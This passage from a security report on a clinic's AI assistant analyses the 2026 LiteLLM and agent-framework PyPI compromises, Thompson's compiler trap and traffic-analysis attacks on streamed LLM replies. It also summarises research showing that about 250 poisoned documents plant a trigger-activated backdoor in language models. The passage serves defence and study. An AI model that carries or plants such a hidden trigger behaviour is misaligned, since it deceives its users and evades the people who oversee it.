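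On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository most Python developers install packages from, and uploaded 1.82.8 soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), 1.82.7 had a credential stealer in the gateway's server code, and 1.82.8 also had a start-up file. The stealer looked for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its source repository.

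LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the malicious packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before anyone reported a problem. PyPI's figure is much more plausible. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions during the attack. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 a minute, but LiteLLM's normal rate for all versions together is about 1,700 a minute. Over 152 minutes, it would be about 780 a minute, or 46% of the normal rate. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations did not specify a version and so took the newest one.

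The number of victims is probably well below 119,000, because one build system may download the same package many times a day.

Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected. LiteLLM says it builds this image with pinned (fixed) versions of its dependencies and without the compromised PyPI packages. Running LiteLLM in a container did not itself protect users, since anyone who built their own image that day with an unpinned copy of LiteLLM could have included the stealer. Users of the official image were also somewhat lucky, because the attacker may have been able to replace it too. Dholakia and Jaff list the credentials for publishing Docker images among those in the shared environment.

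### Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026

Eight months later, an attacker got into the official package for Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) dates the upload of version 1.26.1 to 20:35 UTC on 17 November. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes. Two minutes after that, the attacker uploaded 1.26.2, which lasted about eight minutes. Other accounts have the second version disappearing slightly later, at roughly 21:20 in Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* and about 21:30 in Read's estimate.

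The quarantine removed a package, but the attacker could still publish and uploaded a second version. In it, the attacker restored the file changed in 1.26.1 and moved the trigger to new files, so a search for the names used in the first version would have missed the second.

Both versions ran a credential stealer every time Python started, whether or not a program used the framework. They also loaded the genuine core of version 1.26.0. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* reports that the framework therefore worked as usual, so no malfunction alerted developers. KBY Technologies cites a finding by the security company JFrog that the standard uninstall command also runs the stealer, because it starts Python.

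The stealer collected passwords and keys from settings, files and up to 300 other running programs. It also requested new access tokens from Microsoft's Azure cloud service for the machine it was running on. Changing every stored password would not cancel such a token. Nobody has confirmed that any request succeeded, according to the security company StepSecurity, cited by Help Net Security. JFrog found that one type of request was malformed and would have failed.

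The attacker sent the stolen data to a free service for testing web requests, which accepts at most 100 requests per address. Read and his colleagues at Wiz confirmed that it captured no more than 50 requests. That is a small number for a package with nearly 200,000 downloads a month, but one request from a company's build system could contain the keys to much of its cloud infrastructure.

Nobody has publicly explained how the attacker got permission to publish. Microsoft made some of its code repositories private while it investigated. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that at the end of November the company still could not say when it would reopen the Agent Framework repository.

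### How likely this is for the clinic

The estimated 26% yearly chance that at least one of the clinic's 300 packages becomes malicious assumed a 0.1% chance for each package, independent of the others. That independence is doubtful. Datadog Security Labs traces a single attack campaign through Trivy, npm (the JavaScript package repository), Aqua Security's internal code and the security company Checkmarx before it reached LiteLLM and Telnyx, a telephone-services package. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use credentials stolen from one project's developers to compromise the next.

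Packages also share maintainers, passwords and build services. Suppose the 300 packages form 100 groups of three, each group has a 0.1% yearly chance of compromise, and all three packages in a group are compromised together. The chance of at least one hostile package drops to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, but the clinic then gets three at once. The expected number of hostile packages is 0.3 a year either way. An attack that spreads is worse, because each theft raises the chance of the next, which increases every package's yearly chance of compromise.

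A hostile release also has to reach the clinic. If the clinic updates once a week and a hostile version is available for 152 minutes, the update falls within that period about 1.5% of the time. Multiplying that by 0.3 gives roughly 0.45% a year, far below 26%. A build system that fetches the newest versions every hour would pick up almost every hostile release that stayed available that long.

The lower estimate depends on somebody noticing the compromise quickly. In 2024, an attacker who had spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression package used across Linux. The first malicious version had been public for about five weeks when an engineer found the backdoor while investigating slow logins. A weekly update would pick up any release that stayed public that long.

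### Why reading the source code is not enough

Reading the code before using it is impractical with 300 packages. In both 2026 cases, reading the public source would not have revealed the malicious code, which was only in the uploaded packages. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a much deeper version of the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

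Thompson's example uses a compiler, a program that turns source code written by people into an executable file that a machine can run. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each new version is compiled by an older one. His argument builds up as follows:

1. A program can print a complete copy of its own source code. It can also carry along any extra text and reproduce that too.
2. A compiler can pass on knowledge that its source no longer contains. Somebody first has to tell the C compiler which number represents a certain special character. Once an executable compiler knows the number, the source can refer to the character by its symbol, and each new executable learns the number from the previous one.
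3. Thompson adds a trap to the compiler. When it recognises that it is compiling the Unix login program, it inserts code that accepts a secret password as well as the real one. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the trap.
4. He therefore adds another trap. When the compiler recognises that it is compiling a compiler, it inserts both traps into the result.
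5. He compiles this source once, installs the executable as the official compiler, and deletes both traps from the source.

From then on, the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean. Anyone who recompiles the clean compiler source has to use the existing executable, which puts the traps back. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He said the same trick would work in other programs that handle programs, down to the processor's microcode, and would be harder to find at each lower level. He credited the idea to an Air Force study of an early version of the Multics operating system.

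David A. Wheeler gave the best-known reply in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation, under the name diverse double-compiling. Let A be the suspect compiler's executable, s its published source, and T a different compiler. A(s) means the file that A produces from s. The tester first checks that A(s) = A, so that the compiler reproduces itself exactly, and then does three things:

1. Compile s with T, which gives X = T(s).
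2. Compile s again with X, which gives Y = X(s).
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X's code will differ from A's because T translates programs in its own way. But if neither compiler contains Thompson's traps, X and A are translations of the same source and so do the same job. Given the same input s, they must produce the same output, so Y = X(s) = A(s) = A. If A contains the traps and T does not, X and Y will both be clean, and Y will not match A.

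Wheeler demonstrated the method on real compilers, including GCC, the standard one on Linux. It works only if T contains no trap that affects this test, although T may have other faults. Compiling must also give the same result every time, since otherwise a harmless difference, such as a date in the file, will make the comparison fail. Finally, the machine that does the compiling and comparing must be uncompromised, because an attacker with root could report a match whatever the result.

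To defeat the test, an attacker has to compromise both T and the compiler being tested. The tester can make that harder by repeating the test with several other compilers in place of T. But a match proves only that the executable corresponds to its source, so if the source s contains something harmful, Y will still match A.

### What each defence would have done

Developers can check a package in several ways before they use it, and one further measure limits the damage if the package is malicious. The table shows how each would have worked for someone about to install LiteLLM or agent-framework on the day of the attack.

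| Measure | What it proves | LiteLLM | agent-framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with hashes | The file is the one the developer chose earlier | Stopped, if the choice was made before the attack | Stopped, on the same condition |
| Publisher's signature | Someone with the signing key signed this file | Stopped only if the key was out of the attacker's reach | Unknown |
| Build provenance | A named build service made the file from a named source | Stopped, if the installer required provenance | Probably stopped, on the same condition |
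| Reproducible build | The file matches the public source | Stopped, if someone rebuilt it before installation | Stopped, on the same condition |
| Three-day waiting period | The file is at least three days old and still available | Stopped | Stopped |
| Isolation and outbound blocking | Nothing about the file | Limited the theft | Limited the theft |

**Pinning** uses a lock file that lists the exact version of every package and a hash of its contents. The installer rejects anything that does not match. PyPI points out that a list of version numbers without hashes is not a lock file. Exact version numbers would have been enough in these two cases, because both attackers published under new numbers, but hashes also protect against a changed file under an old number. LiteLLM could have stopped the attack from spreading through Trivy by pinning Trivy to a version from before it was compromised.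 Pinning also prevents repairs from arriving automatically, so somebody at the clinic has to decide when to move to a new version. If they update the lock file while a malicious version is available, it may record the hash of the malicious package.

**Signatures.** Signing releases only helps if the attacker can't get the signing key. LiteLLM has signed its Docker images since the attack. If it had kept a signing key in the old shared environment, the hostile scanner could have stolen it along with the other credentials, and the malicious releases would have had valid signatures. Nobody can say whether signing would have helped agent-framework, because the attacker's route is unknown.

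Build provenance is a statement from a build service about which source and procedure produced a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how hard the statement is to forge. Its first build level requires only that the statement exists. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build steps, so a scanner running as a build step could not read the key.

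PyPI supports a related method called trusted publishing. A project registers its build procedure, and PyPI issues that procedure a short-lived token for each release, so there is no permanent password to steal. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted it after the attacks. It would not have fully protected LiteLLM, because a hostile scanner in the same environment as the publishing step might have requested its own token. Dholakia and Jaff plan to run security scans and publishing in separate environments to prevent this.

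A provenance check would probably have caught the malicious agent-framework releases. Read found no release in Microsoft's source repository that matched version 1.26.1, and the upload lacked one of the two kinds of file that Microsoft normally publishes together. Microsoft's durabletask package had suffered a similar attack earlier in 2026. StepSecurity found three malicious versions of it, uploaded within 35 minutes, with no matching releases or build records. Wiz has not linked the two attacks, but a simple search for a matching release would have revealed a problem in both.

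Provenance does not help if the attacker controls the official build procedure. daily.dev's *elementary data compromised on PyPI and GHCR* describes how an attacker exploited a flaw in a project's build system, forged a signed release and triggered the project's own publishing process. Any provenance statement for that release would have correctly named the project's build service.

**Reproducible builds** would have exposed both attacks, since an untampered build of the public source could not have produced the malicious packages. After the attack, LiteLLM did something close to this by comparing 20 earlier PyPI releases with their source, and all of them matched. Most users will never run this check themselves, so it depends on an independent group that rebuilds each release promptly and publishes the results. It would also miss hostile code that a maintainer puts in the source.

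PyPI recommends a waiting period, in which the installer ignores any package published in the last few days, and gives three days as an example. LiteLLM's malicious versions were available for two and a half hours and Microsoft's for under an hour in total, so this setting would have blocked both without anyone examining the code. Waiting works partly because other people install new packages first and discover problems, and PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users. But three security companies caught the agent-framework releases by studying packages, and they would have done so even if every customer had waited. The more serious drawbacks are that urgent security fixes need an exception and that a three-day wait would not have helped against the xz Utils compromise.

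**Isolation and outbound blocking.** Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that builds should run in environments deleted after each job, with credentials that expire within the hour and no outbound connections except to approved addresses. A strict list would have blocked the addresses both stealers used to send out data, but the malicious code would still have run and could have damaged files. The list has to be enforced on another machine in case the code obtains root, and it has to be short because a stealer can send data through any approved service that accepts uploads from the public.

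The clinic can use lock files, a waiting period and outbound blocking without help from the people who write its packages. Together, these measures take little effort and would have protected it from both attacks. Signatures, provenance and reproducible builds help the clinic only with packages whose publishers have done the work to support them.

### A signature on a model's weights

Developers can sign model weights the same way they sign packages. The signature proves that the weights came from the named publisher and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove anything about how the model behaves, which even the publisher may not know.

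*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many hostile documents in the training data it takes to plant a behaviour in a model. The study, by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others, trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each hostile document contained a short trigger phrase followed by random text. About 250 of them were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, so an attacker did not need to control a fixed share of the data. For the largest model, the hostile documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

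The experiment shows that a stranger who can put text on the web might plant a behaviour in a model that an honest company trains, signs and publishes. But gibberish is a mild result, and the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could plant something as complicated as leaking patient records, or that the behaviour would survive all the further training that a commercial model receives.

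The checks that work for ordinary software are much weaker for model weights. Weights have no readable source code to compare them with. Few publishers release all their training data, and repeating a large training run is expensive and usually gives slightly different numbers, so neither reproducible builds nor Wheeler's method is practical for weights. Testing can find a planted behaviour only if a test happens to trigger it.

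The clinic's gateway can still stop a planted behaviour from sending a record to a stranger, but it can't stop one that leaves allergies out of a summary whenever a certain drug is mentioned.

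## What encrypted traffic reveals to an observer

Suppose the clinic's assumptions all hold, so the server is uncompromised, the three administrators follow the rules and none of the 300 packages is hostile. A receptionist asks the assistant about a patient, and TLS correctly encrypts her question and the reply. Anyone who can watch the network between her computer and the server can still see each packet's timing, direction and size.

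Traffic analysis means inferring facts about encrypted communication from the sizes, times and directions of its packets. It is older than language models. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier research that identified the websites people visited even through Tor, a network meant to hide that information.

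The observer might be an internet provider, a government or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi. The clinic's server is in its own building, so an observer needs a device on the clinic's network to see its traffic. If the clinic moved to a rented confidential machine, its internet provider and the cloud company could also observe the traffic, despite the TEE.

This violates the property that outsiders cannot tell what staff are discussing with the assistant. Property P still holds, since no patient record leaves the clinic.

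### From a sentence to its packet sizes

TLS hides a message's content but not its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relation as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. When a server sends a whole document at once, an observer learns one number. Chat assistants usually reveal far more, because a language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the server sends each token as soon as it is ready. This is called streaming, and it gives the observer a separate size for every token.

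Suppose the clinic's assistant replies "The biopsy shows melanoma." and each token travels in its own packet with 100 bytes of formatting and encryption overhead.

| Token | Characters, counting the space before it | Packet size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | 103 |
| biopsy | 7 | 107 |
| shows | 6 | 106 |
| mel | 4 | 104 |
| anoma | 5 | 105 |
| . | 1 | 101 |

An observer who has used the same software knows the overhead, subtracts it and gets the token lengths 3, 7, 6, 4, 5, 1. These lengths do not identify the sentence, because "The doctor wants tea soon." produces the same ones. Longer replies are much less ambiguous. If token lengths were spread evenly over eight values, there would be about 262,000 possible sequences of six lengths (8⁶) but more than 10¹⁸ sequences of twenty. Real lengths are less evenly spread, so the true numbers are smaller, but they also grow exponentially with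 the number of tokens.

The delays between packets also carry information. Many servers use speculative decoding, which saves time by guessing several tokens ahead and then checking the guesses. As a result, predictable text arrives in bursts, faster than unpredictable text.

The attack on token lengths comes from *What Was Your Prompt?*, a 2024 paper by Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn and Yisroel Mirsky. According to McDonald and Bar Or, the three researchers worked out the lengths from packet sizes, then trained a language model to write plausible sentences with the same sequence of lengths. Cloudflare, which hosts AI models on its network, responded by adding text of random length to each token it sent.

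### Recognising a topic

Whisper Leak, published in November 2025, tests whether an observer can pick out conversations about a topic chosen in advance, which is a more modest aim than reconstructing sentences. McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, chose the legality of money laundering as the topic and tested 28 commercially available models. They wrote 100 phrasings of the question with a language model's help and sent each one 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora sent once each. They added random extra spaces to the questions, which made providers less likely to answer from a stored copy.

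Researchers recorded only the packet sizes and the gaps between packets for each reply. They trained three kinds of classifier to distinguish conversations about money laundering from all others, and tested them on phrasings not used in training.

Recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on topic. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines them into one score, where 100% is perfect.

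According to the paper's text, 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but its own table shows 12 above 98%, one at exactly 98.0%, and 17 above 97%. The discrepancy barely affects the conclusion, since even the lowest score, for one of Amazon's models, was 71.2%. Packet sizes contributed most to the scores of the most exposed models. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100.0% from sizes alone and 64.3% from timing alone.

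These scores come from data in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. Real traffic would contain very few, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a ratio of 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. In the paper's most alarming but least supported result, they report that, for 17 models, an observer could still identify 5–20% of the money laundering conversations with no false positives.

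Let r be the recall, f the share of other conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, and N the number of other conversations for each one on the topic. Then

precision = r / (r + N × f)

With N at 10,000, precision is 100% only if f is zero. A test with no false alarms does not show that f is zero, because after n questions without one, the 95% upper bound on f is still 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The table applies this bound at 20% recall.

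| Other questions tested without a false alarm | Upper bound on f | False alarms per 10,000 | Lowest precision consistent with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,716 (all of them) | 0.026% | 2.6 | 7% |
| 2,343 (a fifth of them) | 0.13% | 12.8 | 1.5% |

The paper does not state how many of the other questions it used for testing, but its results suggest about a fifth of them. For several models, the projected precision drops straight from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm among 2,343 test questions would produce that 10.5%.

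The experiment was too small to show where the real precision falls between these lower limits and 100%. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that the projection extrapolates from their test and write that "conservative interpretation is warranted". Their abstract gives the 100% figure without that warning.

The topic may also have made the classifier's task easier. Most of the 100 phrasings amount to asking whether money laundering is illegal, so the replies were probably similar. The classifier may have learned to recognise one standard answer, which is easier than recognising a broad subject such as cancer.

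This should not reassure the clinic much, because conversations about a sensitive subject are far more common there than in general internet traffic. If one in 50 of the clinic's conversations concerns the observer's topic, an observer who detects 20% of those, with a false-alarm rate of 0.13%, would still be right about roughly 76% of the conversations they flag.

An observer of general traffic can also wait for a second conversation and report only people flagged in both. If one user in 10,000 discusses the topic in both conversations and the false-alarm rate is 0.026%, precision rises from 7% to about 98%, although the observer now catches only 4% of those users. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but a person with unusual interests might trigger them repeatedly.

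### Recovering the conversation

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*, tried to recover both the user's question and the assistant's reply. Their attacker can use the same assistant as the victim, as a curious colleague could. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker sends the assistant thousands of questions and stores each conversation with its traffic pattern.
2. A classifier guesses the topic of the victim's conversation from its traffic, and a second model finds stored conversations with similar patterns.
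3. A language model on the attacker's own computer writes a reply in the style of those examples. The attack forces it to choose tokens whose lengths fit the victim's packets.
4. Another model uses that reply and the examples to guess the question.
5. The attacker sends the guessed question to the real assistant and compares the new traffic with the victim's. Better matches go into the store, and the process repeats up to three times.

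Putting several tokens in one packet did not stop an observer from working out the length of the text. DeepSeek's API, for example, sent packets whose sizes were close to multiples of 266 bytes, so an 804-byte packet held three tokens. Each token came with 264 bytes of fixed formatting, which left 804 − 3 × 264 = 12 characters of text.

The next table shows how often the classifier picked the right topic out of ten for medical and legal conversations. A random guess would be right 10% of the time.

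| Service | From the number of tokens arriving together: medical / legal | With text lengths as well: medical / legal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chat page | 73.3% / 54.5% | 98.2% / 92.9% |
| GPT-4o's programming interface | 11.0% / 10.1% | 73.0% / 80.7% |
| A self-hosted chat page using a GPT model | 11.2% / 10.5% | 92.0% / 89.2% |
| A self-hosted chat page using Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model | 77.7% / 64.9% | 91.6% / 89.6% |

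The self-hosted chat page using a GPT model leaked more than the GPT-4o interface did. OpenAI's interface usually put two tokens in a packet, but the chat page split them up and sent them to the user one at a time. A provider's protection covers only its own connection to the chat page. The clinic's gateway likewise sits between the model and the staff, so the clinic itself has to protect the connection from the gateway to the staff.

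Zhang and colleagues report that 95% of their attempts to recover conversations succeeded, but they counted an attempt as a success if the recovered text was on average at least 50% similar to the original, which is a low bar. The stored examples that the attack retrieved in step 2 already averaged 69% on the medical data and 52% on the legal data, on the same similarity measures. The medical questions also followed a template, with a list of symptoms and a list of possible diseases, so any two looked alike.

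The legal replies are better evidence. The retrieved examples had a character-level similarity of 0.42 to the originals, and the attack raised this to between 0.49 and 0.94. It scored highest on the page using Qwen3-32B, where the attacker had a copy of the same model. Anyone who knows which open-weight model the clinic uses could download a copy. The attack is also cheap. Queries to commercial models cost about $55, and recovering 1,200 conversations took about 150 hours of GPU time.

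### Identifying agents, tasks and models

Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots because they pause to use tools. For example, an agent that draws a picture sends a short description, then nothing for a while, then a large burst of data.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, AgentPrint, that used such patterns to identify 50 popular GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people have customised for particular jobs. On traffic from the live ChatGPT service, it achieved an F1 score of 0.866, where F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Adding traffic from 166 GPTs that the classifier had never seen reduced the score only to 0.848, so the result did not depend on users choosing from a known list.

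Knowing which agents a person uses may reveal their job. In one study, researchers asked 49 people which agents they preferred and tried to infer their occupations from the answers. The correct category was among the top three of twelve 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers simulated the errors that identifying agents from traffic would introduce, rather than capturing these people's traffic, so nobody has shown that an observer can infer a real user's occupation from traffic this way.

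The September 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues compares several such attacks under the same conditions. It contains 60,000 conversations with ten models, plus recordings of teams of agents working on ten kinds of task. The abstract gives higher accuracies than the detailed results do.

| What the observer infers | Accuracy in the abstract | Accuracy in the detailed results | Random guess |
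|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models is answering | 97.7% | 95.7% | 10% |
| Which of six kinds of question the user asked | 76.7% | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| Which of ten kinds of task a team of agents is doing | Up to 90.7% | 85.3–86.0% | 10% |

The paper does not explain the difference. The lower figures are safer to use because the paper describes how it obtained them.

The result for kinds of question matters most to the clinic, because its choice of model is not much of a secret. The kinds were broad, such as summarising, writing code and solving mathematical problems, and the researchers used only ten questions of each. They tested the classifier on questions it had not seen, which rules out simple memorisation, but sixty questions are a small sample of what people ask.

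The benchmark is also a closed world, meaning every test recording belongs to a category the classifier has learned. An observer of real traffic would encounter models and tasks outside these categories, and would have to recognise them as unfamiliar instead of assigning them to known ones. The researchers also assumed that the observer could tell where each conversation began and ended.

The researchers ran all the models on their own server, so the recordings lack the delays and competing traffic of the open internet. They recorded the agent teams' traffic inside a single machine, with every agent using the same small model. The experiments therefore show that the traffic contains the information, but not that an internet provider could extract it this accurately.

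Other results suggest that the attacks are fragile. A classifier trained on teams of agents that talked directly to one another identified tasks much less accurately when a central planner coordinated the team, and vice versa. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. Wrapping each question in extra instructions reduced identification of the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. An attacker could probably reverse some of these drops by training on the new conditions.

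### Comparing the defences

An observer learns from both packet sizes and timing, so a defence that hides only one leaves the other exposed. The table compares five defences. The measured results are from Whisper Leak and are for GPT-4o mini, which McDonald and Bar Or chose for their summary because it was highly exposed and hard to protect with the defences they tried.

| Defence | AUPRC before and after | What the observer still sees | Cost |
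|---|---|---|---|
| Padding each token with random text | 97.5% to 92.9% | The number and timing of packets | Larger packets and a changed message format |
| Batching five tokens into one packet | 98.2% to 94.8% | The size and timing of each batch | Text that appears in lumps |
| Injecting false packets | 98.1% to 93.3% | Real packets mixed with false ones | Two to three times the traffic |
| Sending packets of one size at a constant rate | Not measured | When sending starts and stops | Extra traffic and some delay |
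| Turning streaming off | Not measured | The reply's total length and the time it took | A wait for the whole reply |

The three measured defences cut AUPRC by only 3.5 to 4.8 points, but small changes in AUPRC can matter a lot when the topic is rare. McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, although better attacks may bring it back. Their judgement is plausible when an observer is searching millions of conversations, but much less plausible when the observer is watching a clinic where one conversation in 50 is on the topic.

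Padding works best when timing reveals little. Zhang and colleagues report that, in the NetEcho attack, padding limited the observer to roughly what the number of tokens arriving together revealed. The observer could learn almost nothing from this about the GPT services' traffic, but could still identify the topic 65–78% of the time for the page using Qwen3-32B, because speculative decoding sent the tokens in revealing bursts.

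Sending tokens in batches has an equally mixed record. McDonald and Bar Or simulated batching on recorded traffic and found that batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried. But the attack scored about 99% on two Alibaba models that sent 4.4 tokens at a time on average, and it still scored 83.5% on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 at a time.

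False packets help only in large numbers. When Zhang and colleagues added random copies of real packets, amounting to as much as 20% of the traffic, the accuracy of topic guesses fell by an average of 2%. Adding enough to double the traffic cut accuracy to between 12% and 39%. Individual results were erratic, and in one test accuracy rose from 69% to 94% as the share of false packets went from 1% to 5%.

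Constant-rate sending ought to be much stronger, since every packet looks the same and leaves on schedule whether or not there is text to send. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work for the strength of this method but prefer false packets, which do not delay the text.

None of these studies directly measured the effect of turning streaming off, but the benchmark offers a hint. Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier identified the kind of question 67.4% of the time when it had all the information about the reply, and 37.1% of the time when it had only the reply's overall volume. An observer of unstreamed replies would also know how long each one took, so the figure for them may be somewhat higher than 37.1%.

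McDonald and Bar Or notified the companies in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes by October, but others declined or never replied. The Whisper Leak results predate the fixes, so they do not show how exposed those four companies' services are now.

### Defences the clinic can apply itself

An organisation that uses a hosted model can ask for unstreamed replies if the provider offers them, but otherwise it depends on the provider's choices. The clinic, however, can use any of the five defences itself because it controls both the gateway and the web page where staff type their questions.

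The simplest defense is to turn streaming off. At 30 tokens a second, a 300-token reply takes ten seconds, and the receptionist sees nothing until it is finished. The gateway should also pad the reply to one of a few fixed sizes to hide its exact length. It could hold replies back until a fixed time has passed, though this would make short answers slower.

If staff find the wait too annoying, the gateway can combine batching, padding and a constant rate. It could send exactly 1,000 bytes every half-second while the model is writing. At 30 tokens a second and about 4.5 characters per token, each packet would carry about 68 characters of text, and the rest would be filler. A ten-second reply would use 20 kilobytes, a negligible load on an office network, and the text would reach the screen at most half a second late. The observer would learn only the approximate time the model spent writing.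 The gateway can make even that estimate less precise by continuing to send filler until the next multiple of ten seconds.

The questions need padding too. In the benchmark, an observer could identify a question's kind 51.7% of the time from the encrypted questions alone, because typical sizes ranged from 78 bytes for one kind to 1,388 for another. The clinic's web page could pad shorter questions to 2,000 bytes and split longer ones into several packets of that size.

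These measures do not stop every timing leak. In some systems, a user can work out what others have asked from how quickly a shared cache responds, and padding network traffic does not prevent that.

An observer can still see that the receptionist used the assistant at 9:14 and that the clinic's server contacted the hospital a minute later. To hide this, the clinic would have to send filler traffic all day, whether or not anyone was working, and the hospital would have to agree to receive some of it.

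## Why the limits have to be stated

Even if the clinic adopted every defence it can afford, it would be false to tell its patients simply that the assistant is secure, though they would find that shorter and more comforting than a list of what can still go wrong.

### Claims without conditions

If the clinic says "the assistant keeps patient records private" without stating any conditions, it promises to protect the records from everyone, including the three administrators and anyone who gets root on the server. The clinic's controls do not stop those people, so it cannot keep that promise.

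From at least June 2016, the video-meeting company Zoom told users that it could secure every meeting with end-to-end encryption, in which only the participants hold the keys and the service provider cannot read the contents. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that this was untrue. According to the FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020), Zoom's servers kept keys that could have let the company open its customers' meetings. Zoom's marketing put the company outside the trusted computing base, but its servers were inside it. Customers who believed the marketing had no reason to worry about an intruder with root access to those servers, who might have been able to listen in.

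The FTC also alleged that Zoom advertised 256-bit encryption keys but used 128-bit ones. This did much less harm than the end-to-end claim, because a machine testing a billion billion keys a second would need more than five trillion years, on average, to find a 128-bit key. But a customer who read "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption" had no way of knowing that the key length hardly mattered compared with "end-to-end". Some of those customers were healthcare providers, and the FTC notes that Zoom told them this encryption made its service suitable for remote consultations.

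Leaving something out can be deceptive too. In July 2018 Zoom described an update to its Mac application as minor bug fixes. The update secretly installed a web server on 3.8 million Macs. The server bypassed a safety prompt in Apple's Safari browser and stayed on the computer after the user deleted Zoom. The FTC alleged that the release notes were deceptive because Zoom had not adequately disclosed any of this.

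Zoom settled without paying a fine. The order lasts 20 years, forbids Zoom from misrepresenting its security, and requires an independent assessment every two years. The FTC finalized it in January 2021 by a vote of three to two. Bradbury reports in *FTC finalizes settlement with Zoom* that Zoom had by then begun to offer end-to-end encryption in a technical preview.

### What buyers can compare

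Rohit Chopra, one of the two commissioners who voted against the settlement, thought it far too lenient. Zoom had more than 600,000 paying customers in the summer of 2019, most of them small businesses. Chopra pointed out that small businesses often have no security staff, so they rely on what the seller tells them. Guides comparing Zoom with its competitors covered encryption as well as price. He argued that a company that exaggerates its encryption misleads its own customers and takes business from honest competitors.

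He inferred that deception had contributed to Zoom's success, but nobody in the case measured how many customers chose Zoom for its encryption. The pandemic would have brought it many users anyway. The majority replied that getting more from Zoom would probably have required long litigation with an uncertain outcome. Neither side disputed that customers need accurate claims.

Accurate claims also need to name the adversary. Suppose the clinic is choosing between two hosted assistants that both advertise "strong encryption". One encrypts traffic between the clinic and the provider, whose administrators can read everything. The other also runs on a confidential machine meant to keep its provider's administrators out. The second costs more, but the clinic can't tell what the extra money buys. It will probably choose the cheaper one, which gives the second provider less reason to keep paying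 for the protection. If both providers had to complete the sentence "We do not protect your records from…", the clinic could compare them quickly.

### Who guards the network

People also learn from a stated exclusion which jobs are theirs. If the clinic's contractor builds the gateway assuming that a firewall protects it, and the clinic assumes that the contractor has dealt with security, nobody installs a firewall, even though both acted reasonably on the information they had.

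Ray, an open-source framework for running AI programs across many machines, is the best-documented test of whether stating the limits in writing works. Users send jobs to a group of machines running Ray, called a cluster, and the cluster runs whatever code the jobs contain. For years it did this without requiring a login.

The *Security* page of Ray's documentation does state this limit: "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." It makes platform providers, who supply the machines, responsible for keeping the cluster on a controlled network. Developers must run only code they trust and use separate clusters for jobs that need isolation from one another.

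Some of the companies responsible for that work have done it. Google Cloud tells customers to restrict network traffic to Ray because submitting a job requires no authentication. *Implementing best practices* from Red Hat cites Ray's documentation and describes a version of Red Hat's AI platform that enforces the controlled network by default, so customers are protected even if they don't know about the exclusion.

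### Sorting bug reports

In August 2023 the security company Bishop Fox privately told Anyscale, which maintains Ray, about the missing login. In November the missing login became one of five Ray entries in the CVE catalogue, a public list of software flaws. Anyscale fixed the other four but disputed this one, CVE-2023-48022.

Anyscale gave its reasons in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). Ray exists to run code that people send it. One of the four repaired flaws let someone run code through the dashboard, the web page for managing a cluster, by sending a malformed web address. Anyone who could do that could already submit the same code as an ordinary job, so the flaw gave them no new power. By the same reasoning, the lack of a login was part of the design.

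By this reasoning, a flaw is a vulnerability only if it lets an adversary do something that the design does not already allow that adversary to do. The table applies this test to three reports about Ray, including a later one from 2025.

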